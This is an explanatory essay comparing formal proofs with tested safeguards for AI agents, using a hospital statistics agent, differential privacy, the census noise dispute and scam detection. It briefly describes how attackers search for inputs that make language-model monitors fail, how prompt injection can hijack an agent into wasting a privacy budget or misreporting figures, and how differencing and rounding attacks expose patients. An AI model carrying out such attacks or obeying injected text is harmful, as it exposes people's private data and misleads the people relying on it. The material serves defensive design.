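# Formal guarantees and probabilistic safeguards for AI agents: deciding which tasks need which

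## What a formal guarantee promises and what a tested safeguard promises

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The tasks people give agents differ greatly in how much failure they can tolerate. Suppose a hospital has an agent answer researchers' questions by publishing statistics from medical records. Nobody can take back a published figure, anyone may combine it with other figures, and a patient whose diagnosis leaks never agreed to the risk. The hospital therefore needs a stated property of its releases to hold every time. Now suppose an agent reads its user's incoming messages and warns her when one looks like a scam. No one can define a scam exactly, and the agent will miss some. It is still useful because the user is better off hearing about most scams than none,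 provided she does not take silence as proof that a message is honest.

The hospital needs a formal guarantee, a proof that a precisely stated property holds in every case the stated assumptions cover. The specification is the exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and the proof shows that the system meets it. The scam warning is a probabilistic safeguard, a protection that fails some of the time, at a rate people know only by measuring it. Many such safeguards are classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "scam" and "honest". Another kind is a model's trained habit of refusing certain requests. Letting a harmful case through is called a miss, and blocking or flagging a harmless one is called a false alarm.

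### The machinery around the model

A tool call is one request from the model to one tool, such as a request to search the mailbox, open a page or write a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. An engineer can read ordinary software before it runs, but no programmer has written out the agent's sequence of calls in advance. The model chooses them as it goes, starting from the user's plain-language request.

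Someone therefore has to decide on a policy, the set of written rules on which actions the agent may take and where data may flow. Christodorescu and colleagues sketch a three-line policy for an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in the user's session. The right policy changes if the user then asks for a summary of the issue.

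A reference monitor is a component that checks every requested action against the policy before the action happens. The glossary entry *general reference monitor concept*, from the US standards institute NIST, is more abstract and covers the properties any mechanism must have to enforce a constraint. Security engineers have traditionally required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that no request can bypass it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. NIST's entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware and firmware as well as software, wherever they help enforce the policy.

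Most monitors that engineers trust are deterministic controls, which are fixed rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model. For instance, a few lines of code could remove every count below ten from the hospital's releases. A developer could also use a language model as the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor which correctly refuses access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, that an attacker can exploit those failures, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. They compare such a monitor with the hardware setting that stops a computer from running stored data as a program, which few people would rely on if it worked only most of the time.

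Training has the same weakness. A model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which varies with the input and context. Christodorescu and colleagues call building provable defences on such behaviour "challenging—perhaps impossible". This is an expert judgement, not a proven result, but it explains why so much work on securing agents puts the decisive check outside the model.

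### Proofs about chance, and code without proofs

Guarantees in cryptography always involve chance. An attacker may guess a secret key of 128 random bits, and a single guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A billion billion guesses raise that to about 3 in 10²¹. These probabilities can be part of a guarantee because mathematicians derive them from the length of the key. A full security proof also states an assumption, such as that nobody can factor very large numbers in a feasible time, and shows that an attacker who did much better than guessing would disprove it. *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* (Szyller, 2026), a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, describes breaking such a scheme as solving a problem nobody had managed to solve.

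Differential privacy is a guarantee of this type. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats it as the formal bound for releases that aggregate many records, such as the hospital's. A scam filter's 1% miss rate is also a probability, but it comes from counting and describes the messages that were counted.

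A rule can be fixed in code without being proved to achieve its purpose. The rule against releasing counts below ten works the same way every time, but it allows the release of both the number of a town's residents with some disease, 41, and the number of those under ninety, 40. If the town has only one resident aged ninety or older, anyone who sees both counts can infer that she has the disease, even though the code ran exactly as written.

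Fixed rules also depend on the facts they are given. When a classifier supplies the fact (“this document is confidential”), its errors carry over into the rule's decisions. According to *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), deterministic techniques can use such noisy judgements only through ad hoc thresholds, a problem that is most acute when agents share documents.

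### What lies outside the proof

A proof shows that a description of a system meets a specification, but both can leave things out. For example, researchers had proved that the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protects most home Wi-Fi networks, keeps the session key private and confirms the identity of both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key it had negotiated. An attacker could make a device install the same key again, which reset counters that the encryption depended on. The attack did not reveal the key or let the attacker impersonate anyone in the handshake, so the theorems remained true even though the protection failed. Other researchers later built a more detailed model in which the attack appears, and used it to prove that certain countermeasures stop it.

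It is good practice to publish a proof's assumptions along with the proof. seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which that proof depends. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as the model of it predicts, and devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The developers also state that the model used in the proof that secrets do not leak omits some channels, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

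They do not regard the list as a weakness, with good reason, because the proof lets a sceptic check a short list instead of trusting many thousands of lines of code. Verification can also, as seL4's developers put it, prove the absence of bugs and not just their presence, which no amount of testing can do.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well formal guarantees hold in practice by looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program correctly. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the tools that check or build the proofs, and two were in specifications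 or their tests. They searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind.

One of the eleven shows how ordinary such errors are. A server called Verdi assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When the network had delivered only part of it, the server sometimes tried to read the fragment and crashed. A bug in a verification tool can be worse, because two of the three could make the tool accept incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough to act on. Proof eliminated errors from the part it covered, and the remaining ones were at the border of that part, in a few hundred lines that testers could check.

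In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that other evidence is needed to show whether the description fits the real world. In practice, much of that evidence comes from testing, which also has limits.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and is very nearly 3/n when p is small. So a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended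 this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and gave it for n above 30.

After 3,000 clean runs, a developer knows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 messages a day could still fail about ten times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise it by more than half, to about 1.6 in a million.

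Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence failure-free operation can give in systems that must almost never fail. Their example is the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. On their analysis, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for a billion hours (more than 100,000 years) without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

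Starting with a favourable opinion of the software hardly helps, because an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million from the start. A developer's good record does not justify that belief either. If a method of building software has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same style of reasoning puts the chance of an eleventh success at about 92%. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data for a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only once in about 5,000 years of running.

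The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly gather. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a numerical ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though readers have often taken the argument to set one. Cheap computers have moved the limit, because engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing. But the simulation may not resemble real use, and runs may be wrongly marked as passes or failures. Both problems apply fully to agents. A developer may test an agent on a million simulated mailboxes, but the results are useful only to the extent that those mailboxes resemble real ones.

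Testing is still adequate where a modest rate is enough. A few thousand labelled messages will show whether a scam warning catches seven in ten scams or nine in ten, which is most of what its user needs to know. Where failure would be dangerous, Littlewood and Strigini also describe how to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines of the time let engineers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, whatever its makers believed, so the rest of the protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

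### Many steps and many attempts

Small failure rates compound over the steps of a task. If an agent needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it completes the task with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To complete the task 99% of the time, it has to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 6,000 trials without a failure to support that figure for a single kind of step.

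An attacker benefits from the same arithmetic, because one success is enough. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

Both sums assume independence, which doesn't hold for real agents, so the actual risk may be lower or higher than calculated. An agent may notice a slip at step 6 and repair it at step 7, or it may misread the task at step 1 and get every later step wrong. An attacker gains nothing by resending the same message to an unchanging filter, because the verdict is the same each time, but one who varies the message may learn from each refusal.

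Designers are most tempted to assume that failures are independent when they stack safeguards, which is also when the assumption is least safe. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments on a closely related problem, in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

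The meaning of a published attack rate therefore depends on what it counts. "The attack succeeded 1% of the time" may mean that 1% of single attempts succeeded, in which case an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It may also mean that 1% of attackers succeeded when each had 100 attempts, which implies a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt if attempts are independent. The per-attempt rates in these two cases differ by a factor of about 100. An average over many test scenarios can also hide how success is distributed among them. A 1% average could mean that attacks succeed once in 100 attempts in every scenario, so repeated attempts help the attacker in all of them, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, so repeated attempts don't help. These distinctions matter for the rates that researchers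 have measured on agents that read strangers' messages.

### An attacker who chooses the input

A failure rate is an average over some collection of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system fails far more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate the failure rate in one environment from tests in another. A hostile environment is the extreme case, because an adaptive attacker knows the defence, changes the attack in response and can try again.

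Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 1,000 messages in a collection of last year's scams. A scammer who has a copy of the classifier, or something that behaves like it, rewords a message until it passes and then sends it to a million people. The miss rate for those million messages is 100%. The original measurement was accurate for last year's scams, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to evade this classifier.

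An attacker's search for inputs that cause a violation is easier against a language model than against ordinary software. A conventional program accepts a fixed set of instructions with clear boundaries, while a language model turns text into long lists of numbers that vary continuously. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that attackers can use search and optimisation methods to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation. Plain prompting has often been enough to make deployed agents misuse their tools.

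Developers can respond by hiring people to attack the system and counting how often they succeed. This is far more informative than testing on ordinary inputs. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that none does. Szyller argues that such an audit catches implementation bugs and mistaken assumptions but supplies no bound, because a bound would require assuming that the auditors are the best attackers there will ever be. The 3/n rule doesn't solve this problem, because three thousand failed attacks by one team are not independent draws from the attacks that someone else will invent next year. The resulting bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to that team, with the ideas it had at the time.

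A proof that covers every input also covers any input an attacker might find, however long they search. The attacker has to target the proof's assumptions instead, as with the Wi-Fi key that a device could install twice. Szyller describes differential privacy as having this strength, because its limit on what an adversary can learn about any one person holds regardless of the adversary's prior knowledge or strategy. A rival hospital could study the published statistics for years and learn no more about any one patient than the limit permits. The theorem does not cover a thief who copies the database itself.

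## Releasing statistics about people

The hospital cannot take back a published figure, so it has to guard against readers who hold information it has never seen, such as a voter list, a stolen customer file or a neighbour's memory of an ambulance. It has to decide now whether the figure will be safe when combined with everything people will know in twenty years, and it cannot hire testers who already have that information.

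### Subtracting one count from another

Suppose the hospital has a small rehabilitation unit and lets an agent answer statistical questions about its patients. One researcher asks how many patients admitted before 3 March had a history of alcohol dependence, and the agent answers 812. A month later another researcher asks the same question about patients admitted before 4 March, and the agent answers 813. The unit admitted only one person on 3 March, so a colleague who drove him there can subtract the first count from the second and learn that he has a history of alcohol dependence.

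Security researchers call this a differencing attack. It works the same way as the earlier example, in which two counts exposed the town's oldest resident, and it doesn't require either researcher to mean any harm.

If the agent checks only for pairs of questions that differ by one patient, an attacker can spread the subtraction over more questions. For example, the attacker can add the number of men with the history to the number of women with it, then subtract the number among all patients except one. The result shows whether that patient has the history, though no two of the three questions differ by a single person. In general, determining whether a new question completes such a combination is computationally intractable. Refusals can also leak information if the agent refuses only when the true answer would be revealing.

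In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough random counting questions can reconstruct nearly all of a database. So even with better rules for screening questions, a system that keeps answering can protect people only if its answers are somewhat inaccurate.

### Removing names

Many organisations rely instead on redaction, removing names, phone numbers and other identifiers from records before publishing them. An agent could do this quickly with a classifier that recognises identifiers. If the records contain a million identifiers and the classifier finds 99.9% of them, the hospital publishes the other 1,000. A company that shares files among its own staff might accept that rate, because it can delete a file when someone notices a mistake. The hospital cannot take back published records, and anyone with a better classifier next year can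 use it to find identifiers that the first one missed.

Even perfect detection would leave people exposed, because ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) reports that birth date, gender and postal code together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. A redactor could remove all three and still leave treatment dates, rare diagnoses and the number of a patient's children. Nobody can list in advance every combination that a future reader will recognise.

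### Limiting what one record can change

With differential privacy, nobody has to sort facts into identifying and harmless ones. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a database and produces a result for publication, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

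Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one patient's record can make no result more than 1.65 times as likely. An attacker might know every other record in the database and think it equally likely that this patient's record is in or out. After seeing the result, this attacker can guess right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 62%, compared with 50% from tossing a coin.

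Differential privacy limits only what a patient's own record adds to the statistics. If the statistics show that smokers often develop lung disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about a particular smoker whether or not her record was in the database. Differential privacy allows this because the statistics would have been almost the same without her record.

Many systems use a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the formula. As de Medeiros and colleagues point out, a procedure can meet the looser version and still do anything with probability δ, including publishing the entire database. Publishers therefore have to keep δ tiny.

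### Adding noise to a count

The standard way to publish a count is to add a random number to it. The size of that number depends on the count's sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true answer. One patient changes a count of patients by at most 1, so that count's sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8. The published count falls within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time.

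At scale 2, the probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, for each unit of distance from zero. Suppose the hospital publishes 814.3. That figure is 2.3 away from 812 and 1.3 away from 813, so it is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 813. One person can change the true count by at most 1, so their presence or absence can never change the likelihood of a published figure by more than this factor.

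The two counts from the rehabilitation unit might now be reported as 809.6 and 815.1. The colleague can still subtract them, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true difference of 1. The noise matters little to someone studying alcohol dependence, because an error of 6 in 812 is less than 1%.

The cost of protection depends on ε, as these figures for a single count show.

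| ε | Largest probability ratio | Best possible rate of correct guesses by an undecided attacker | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.14 |

### A budget for every answer

Suppose someone asks for the same count 1,000 times and the hospital adds fresh noise each time. Averaging the answers cuts the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.09, which leaves almost no doubt about the true count. A rule called composition accounts for such repeated releases. It states that the total ε for several results from the same data is at most the sum of their individual values. For twenty counts at ε = 0.5 each, that sum is 10, so the probability ratio can be as large as e^10, about 22,000.

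That is a worst case, and a simple attack may achieve much less. Someone who knows that the true count is either 812 or 813 will pick the right one about 61% of the time after one noisy answer, and about 79% of the time after averaging 20 answers to the same question. More refined composition theorems give lower totals in exchange for a small δ, but the guarantee still weakens as releases accumulate.

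A publisher therefore sets a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when the budget runs out. If a total of 1 is split equally among 20 counts, each count gets ε = 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of about 28. Careful planning allows more counts from the same budget. If one table divides patients into ten age groups, each patient appears in only one group, so the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count.

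If three hospitals hold the same patient's record and each releases statistics with an ε of 1, the releases together have an ε of up to 3. Each hospital's guarantee is still correct, but it doesn't cover the patient's total exposure.

### Correct theorems and faulty code

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes ideal random numbers, but ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and so leave gaps between the values they can represent. When a program adds noise to 812, the gaps fall in slightly different places than when it adds noise to 813. Some outputs are possible with only one of the two counts, so an attacker who sees such an output learns the exact count. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this weakness in 2012, and de Medeiros and colleagues report that other researchers have since exploited floating-point errors in a series of attacks.

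More ordinary programming mistakes are also common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They ran each program on two databases that differed in one record, using identical noise in both runs. If steps that should not depend on the data still differed, the program was leaking information that the noise did not protect. They also measured how much the values differed between runs before noise was added, and compared that with the sensitivity the programmer had declared.

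One library removed extreme values from the data but then computed its statistic from the original data, so a single outlier could change the result by any amount. In another, the formula for the noise scale could equal zero, in which case the program published the true value. A third ran two procedures that each used ε of the privacy budget but recorded only one of them, so the actual privacy loss was twice the reported amount. There may be more bugs, because Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each implementation at the first one they found. They found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP.

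Auditors can also attack a program from outside by trying to tell from its output whether a particular record was in the data. Suppose a program claims ε = 0.5, and an attack correctly flags 30% of the people who were in the data while wrongly flagging 10% of those who were not. The ratio of these rates is 3, above the 1.65 that ε = 0.5 permits, so with enough trials the auditor has disproved the claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes this as refuting a guarantee statistically, and cites bugs in many implementations, some of which broke the guarantee completely.

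Engineers can remove some of these errors by proving the code correct. SampCert, by de Medeiros and colleagues, contains programs that draw Laplace and Gaussian noise. The programs avoid floating-point numbers by drawing whole-number noise with exact arithmetic. SampCert also includes more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The proofs show that each program produces exactly the intended distribution. Amazon Web Services uses this code in its differential privacy products, and the Gaussian sampler runs faster than an earlier unverified implementation.

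SampCert also includes a checked proof of composition for questions that depend on earlier answers, as an agent's normally do. But a proof about a noise sampler does not show that another program gave it the right sensitivity. If a hospital's code counts admissions instead of patients but still declares a sensitivity of 1, a patient with 40 admissions can change the count by 40, so noise of scale 2 gives her an ε of 20. The hospital can fix this by capping each patient's contribution at, say, five admissions and using a scale of 10.

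### Asking a model to check the privacy

An agent that writes its own analysis code could make any of these mistakes, so it matters whether language models can recognise them. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 713 descriptions of algorithms, and models must judge whether each algorithm meets a stated privacy guarantee. In 588, the algorithm adds noise by a textbook method. The other 125 come from research papers, and Wang and colleagues altered many of those, for example by removing an assumption or claiming a stronger guarantee than the algorithm supports.

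GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 99.5% of the textbook questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 92.3%. Most models had trouble with a method that adds noise to several values and reports which is largest. They accepted half the noise the method needed, apparently because that amount is correct for a simple count.

The research algorithms were harder. GPT-5.5 did best, with 88% correct, while always answering "no" would have scored 66%. About one in five of the algorithms it approved did not meet the stated guarantee. That proportion depends on the mixture of sound and faulty examples, but an organisation that relied on such approvals would risk publishing data with less protection than it believed.

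One question concerned the rule that counts for ten age groups can be released with the same privacy loss as a single count, provided no person belongs to two groups. Wang and colleagues changed the condition to require only that consecutive groups not overlap, which allows the same person to appear in the first and third. GPT-5.5 wrongly approved the changed version in all five trials. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it, in one of its five trials.

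The models had no tools, and they did better on the hardest questions when Wang and colleagues supplied the relevant theorem. Newer models will probably make fewer errors. But these questions only test whether a model can judge a written algorithm, and code that implements a correct algorithm can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues leave detecting privacy violations in code to future work. For now, a model's approval is a probabilistic safeguard, useful for catching mistakes early. An agent can also write a proof for a program such as Lean to check. The hospital then relies on the checker and the specification instead of the model's judgement.

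### Letting the agent ask without letting it look

The hospital can avoid depending on the agent's competence by not giving the agent access to the records. The agent turns a researcher's plain-language question into a structured request, such as a count of patients admitted before a certain date with a certain diagnosis, and sends it to a separate program that holds the database. That program checks that the request is a permitted type, calculates the sensitivity itself and looks up the remaining budget. If there is enough, the program deducts the amount the request uses, adds noise to the count and returns the result. The agent then explains the result to the researcher.

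The program is a reference monitor in the sense of the previous section, and the agent stays outside the trusted computing base for privacy. This works because of another theorem about differential privacy, immunity to post-processing, by which nothing computed from a noisy result without going back to the data can weaken the guarantee. The agent may summarise the count, combine it with others or post it online. Even an attacker who takes control of the agent through a prompt injection (text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction) learns no more about any patient than the budget allows.

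An attacker who hijacks the agent could still spend the whole budget on useless questions or make it report 812 as 218. The privacy proof does not guarantee that what the agent writes is true, so the hospital should publish the program's output next to the agent's explanation.

Several details decide whether the separation works. The budget must belong to the database, because an attacker who received a new one with each conversation could start 20 conversations and get 20 budgets. The program must not accept a sensitivity that the agent supplies. It should also store its answers, so that a repeated question returns the same noisy number without using more of the budget. Error messages and response times need attention too, because a query that fails only when a certain patient is in the database reveals her presence even if no statistic is released.

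Researchers have already built agents for the planning half of this arrangement. *LAFA* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents break a plain-language question into operations for federated analytics, which computes statistics while the data stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Another agent merges duplicate operations. Planning is a sensible use of a model because a poor plan wastes effort but need not expose anyone. Whether the published results are differentially private still depends on what the operations do with the data.

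### When the agent has read the records

The hospital could more simply give the agent the records and tell it to report only noisy totals. But the agent might add noise to the count correctly and then write beside it that the figure includes "a retired judge admitted in March". That description would not satisfy the formula, even though the count does. An attacker could also ask a series of harmless-looking questions and work out a patient's details from small differences in the wording of the replies.

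*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes this gradual reconstruction as a risk for businesses that connect models to internal databases. The usual defence is to filter questions and answers, but Yang and Zhu consider the guarantees limited because developers tailor these filters to particular prompts or kinds of sensitive data.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and Yang and Zhu work out how much differential privacy this randomness could provide. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Suppose that changing one record can change any score by at most Δ. Let T be the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it rises, and let L be the number of tokens in the answer. Then the whole answer satisfies differential privacy with ε no greater than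 2ΔL/T.

The bound grows with every token. With Δ = 0.1, temperature T = 1 and an answer of 300 tokens, it equals 60, which allows a probability ratio of about 10²⁶. Lowering the temperature weakens the bound further, and raising the temperature enough to help would make the text less coherent. The theorem also requires a limit on Δ, which may be very large for a model that can copy a diagnosis straight from a record.

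Some methods can let a model use private examples with a formal privacy guarantee. One kind divides the examples into groups, combines the model's answers for each group, and adds noise to the result. The guarantee holds only if the noise is large enough. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes a case where the sensitivity is 2 divided by the number of groups. If there is only one group, a developer who assumes the sensitivity is 1 will add half the necessary noise. The paper's audit detected the resulting violation.

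### The dispute over the US census

Critics of differential privacy object that it forces a choice between weak protection and bad data. The arithmetic of the privacy budget lends this some support. If one person's record contributes to 1,000 separate counts and the total ε is 1, simple composition leaves 0.001 for each count, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400. That would make any count for a village useless. Giving each count an ε of 0.5 makes the noise small, but the total is then 500, and the formal limit is almost meaningless. Better accounting and careful choice of tables reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it.

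The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for detailed results of the 2020 census because faster computers and commercial data files had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests made many users fear the figures would be useless for drawing voting districts. Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the method but later dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country drew their districts with the noisy data. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress.

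In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from its new statistical products. The ban also covers older techniques such as swapping records between places. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. The bureau must now protect people mainly by coarsening the data, for example by rounding figures or grouping ages. It may withhold figures as a last resort.

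The department's concern is reasonable because users may distrust figures that an agency has deliberately altered. Its spokesperson told reporters that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence, but did not reply when asked for examples. Opponents say the permitted methods also damage data. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the bureau's move to differential privacy, told Michigan Public that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of researchers and data users predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both.

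The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* adds that the 2020 census method quantified the risk of disclosure, made more detailed tables possible and let the bureau report the method's effect on data quality more openly than in earlier censuses. This is the better argument for noise, because users who know the noise's distribution can account for it in their calculations, but they can't use a table that the bureau never publishes.

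The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blames the ban directly for an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey of households. The delay was announced in August. For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and ask the public for comments.

The result that Dinur and Nissim proved applies to both sides. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between detail and privacy. Differential privacy defines that trade-off exactly, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a publisher can make its data useful only with an ε of 500, it should publish fewer statistics or admit that the formula gives little protection.

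Coarsening is easier to defend for a census than for the hospital's agent, because a census office chooses its tables in advance and can study them together, while the agent answers questions chosen by strangers. Suppose the agent rounds every count to the nearest ten, and the rehabilitation unit admits one patient a day. An attacker asks how many patients admitted before 1 March had a history of alcohol dependence, then repeats the question for 2 March and each later date in the year. The answer stays the same on most days, but when it jumps from 810 to 820, the true count has gone from 814 to 815, so the patient admitted on the earlier of the two cut-off dates has that history. This attack identifies one in ten such patients with certainty, and the rounding protects the other nine from it.

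## Warning someone about a scam

Nobody can write a formula that defines a scam, as the hospital can for what its releases must never reveal. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of a website that offers airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The offer is a bargain if the owner pays the refunds and a fraud if he keeps the money. The page reads the same either way, so no program can prove from the text alone which it is.

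A developer could instead write an exact rule, such as one that flags every message asking for gift cards, and prove that the code follows it. But that rule would also flag a nephew asking for a gift card for his birthday, and scammers would evade it by asking for bank transfers. The evidence is also often split between companies. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, point out that scammers usually talk to victims on a chat platform and collect the money on a payment platform, so neither platform has enough information to detect the fraud.

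An agent that warns its user about suspicious messages can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the user still decides what to do, and the mistakes don't themselves send money or publish secrets. If the agent misses a scam, the user reads the message with the same knowledge and doubts she would have had without it. If it flags an honest message, she spends a minute checking.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

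Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector flags 90% of scams and 1% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 scams and 999 of the 99,900 honest messages. Users therefore see 1,089 warnings, and only about 8% of them are right, even though the detector classifies 99% of all messages correctly.

In general, if a share π of messages are scams, and the detector flags a share r of scams and a share f of honest messages, the share of warnings that are right is

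πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When scams are rare, the result depends heavily on f, because f applies to nearly every message. Payment fraud is rarer still, at about 1 in 10,000 transactions according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). If a detector with the same error rates checked payments, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right.

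Most detectors score each message and warn the user if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more scams but also flags more honest messages. The invented figures below show how one detector might perform on the same 100,000 messages at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Scams caught | Scams missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
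| Low | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Very high | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a warning about a real scam saves £100 on average, after allowing for people who would have ignored the scam anyway and people who ignore the warning, and a false alarm wastes 50p of someone's time. At the medium threshold, the 90 correct warnings save £9,000 and the false alarms cost about £500. The low threshold would catch seven more scams, saving another £700, but the extra false alarms would cost about £2,000. The high threshold would cut the cost of false alarms by about £450 but prevent £2,000 less fraud.

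So a detector whose warnings are wrong 92% of the time can be the best one available. But this calculation assumes that people take the hundredth warning as seriously as the first.

### Scam detection on phones

Google has built scam detectors into Android's phone and messaging apps. An AI model on the phone checks calls for speech patterns common in fraud and shows a warning while the caller is still talking. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says that the phone doesn't store the conversation or send it anywhere. Users have to turn call detection on, and it never runs on calls with their contacts.

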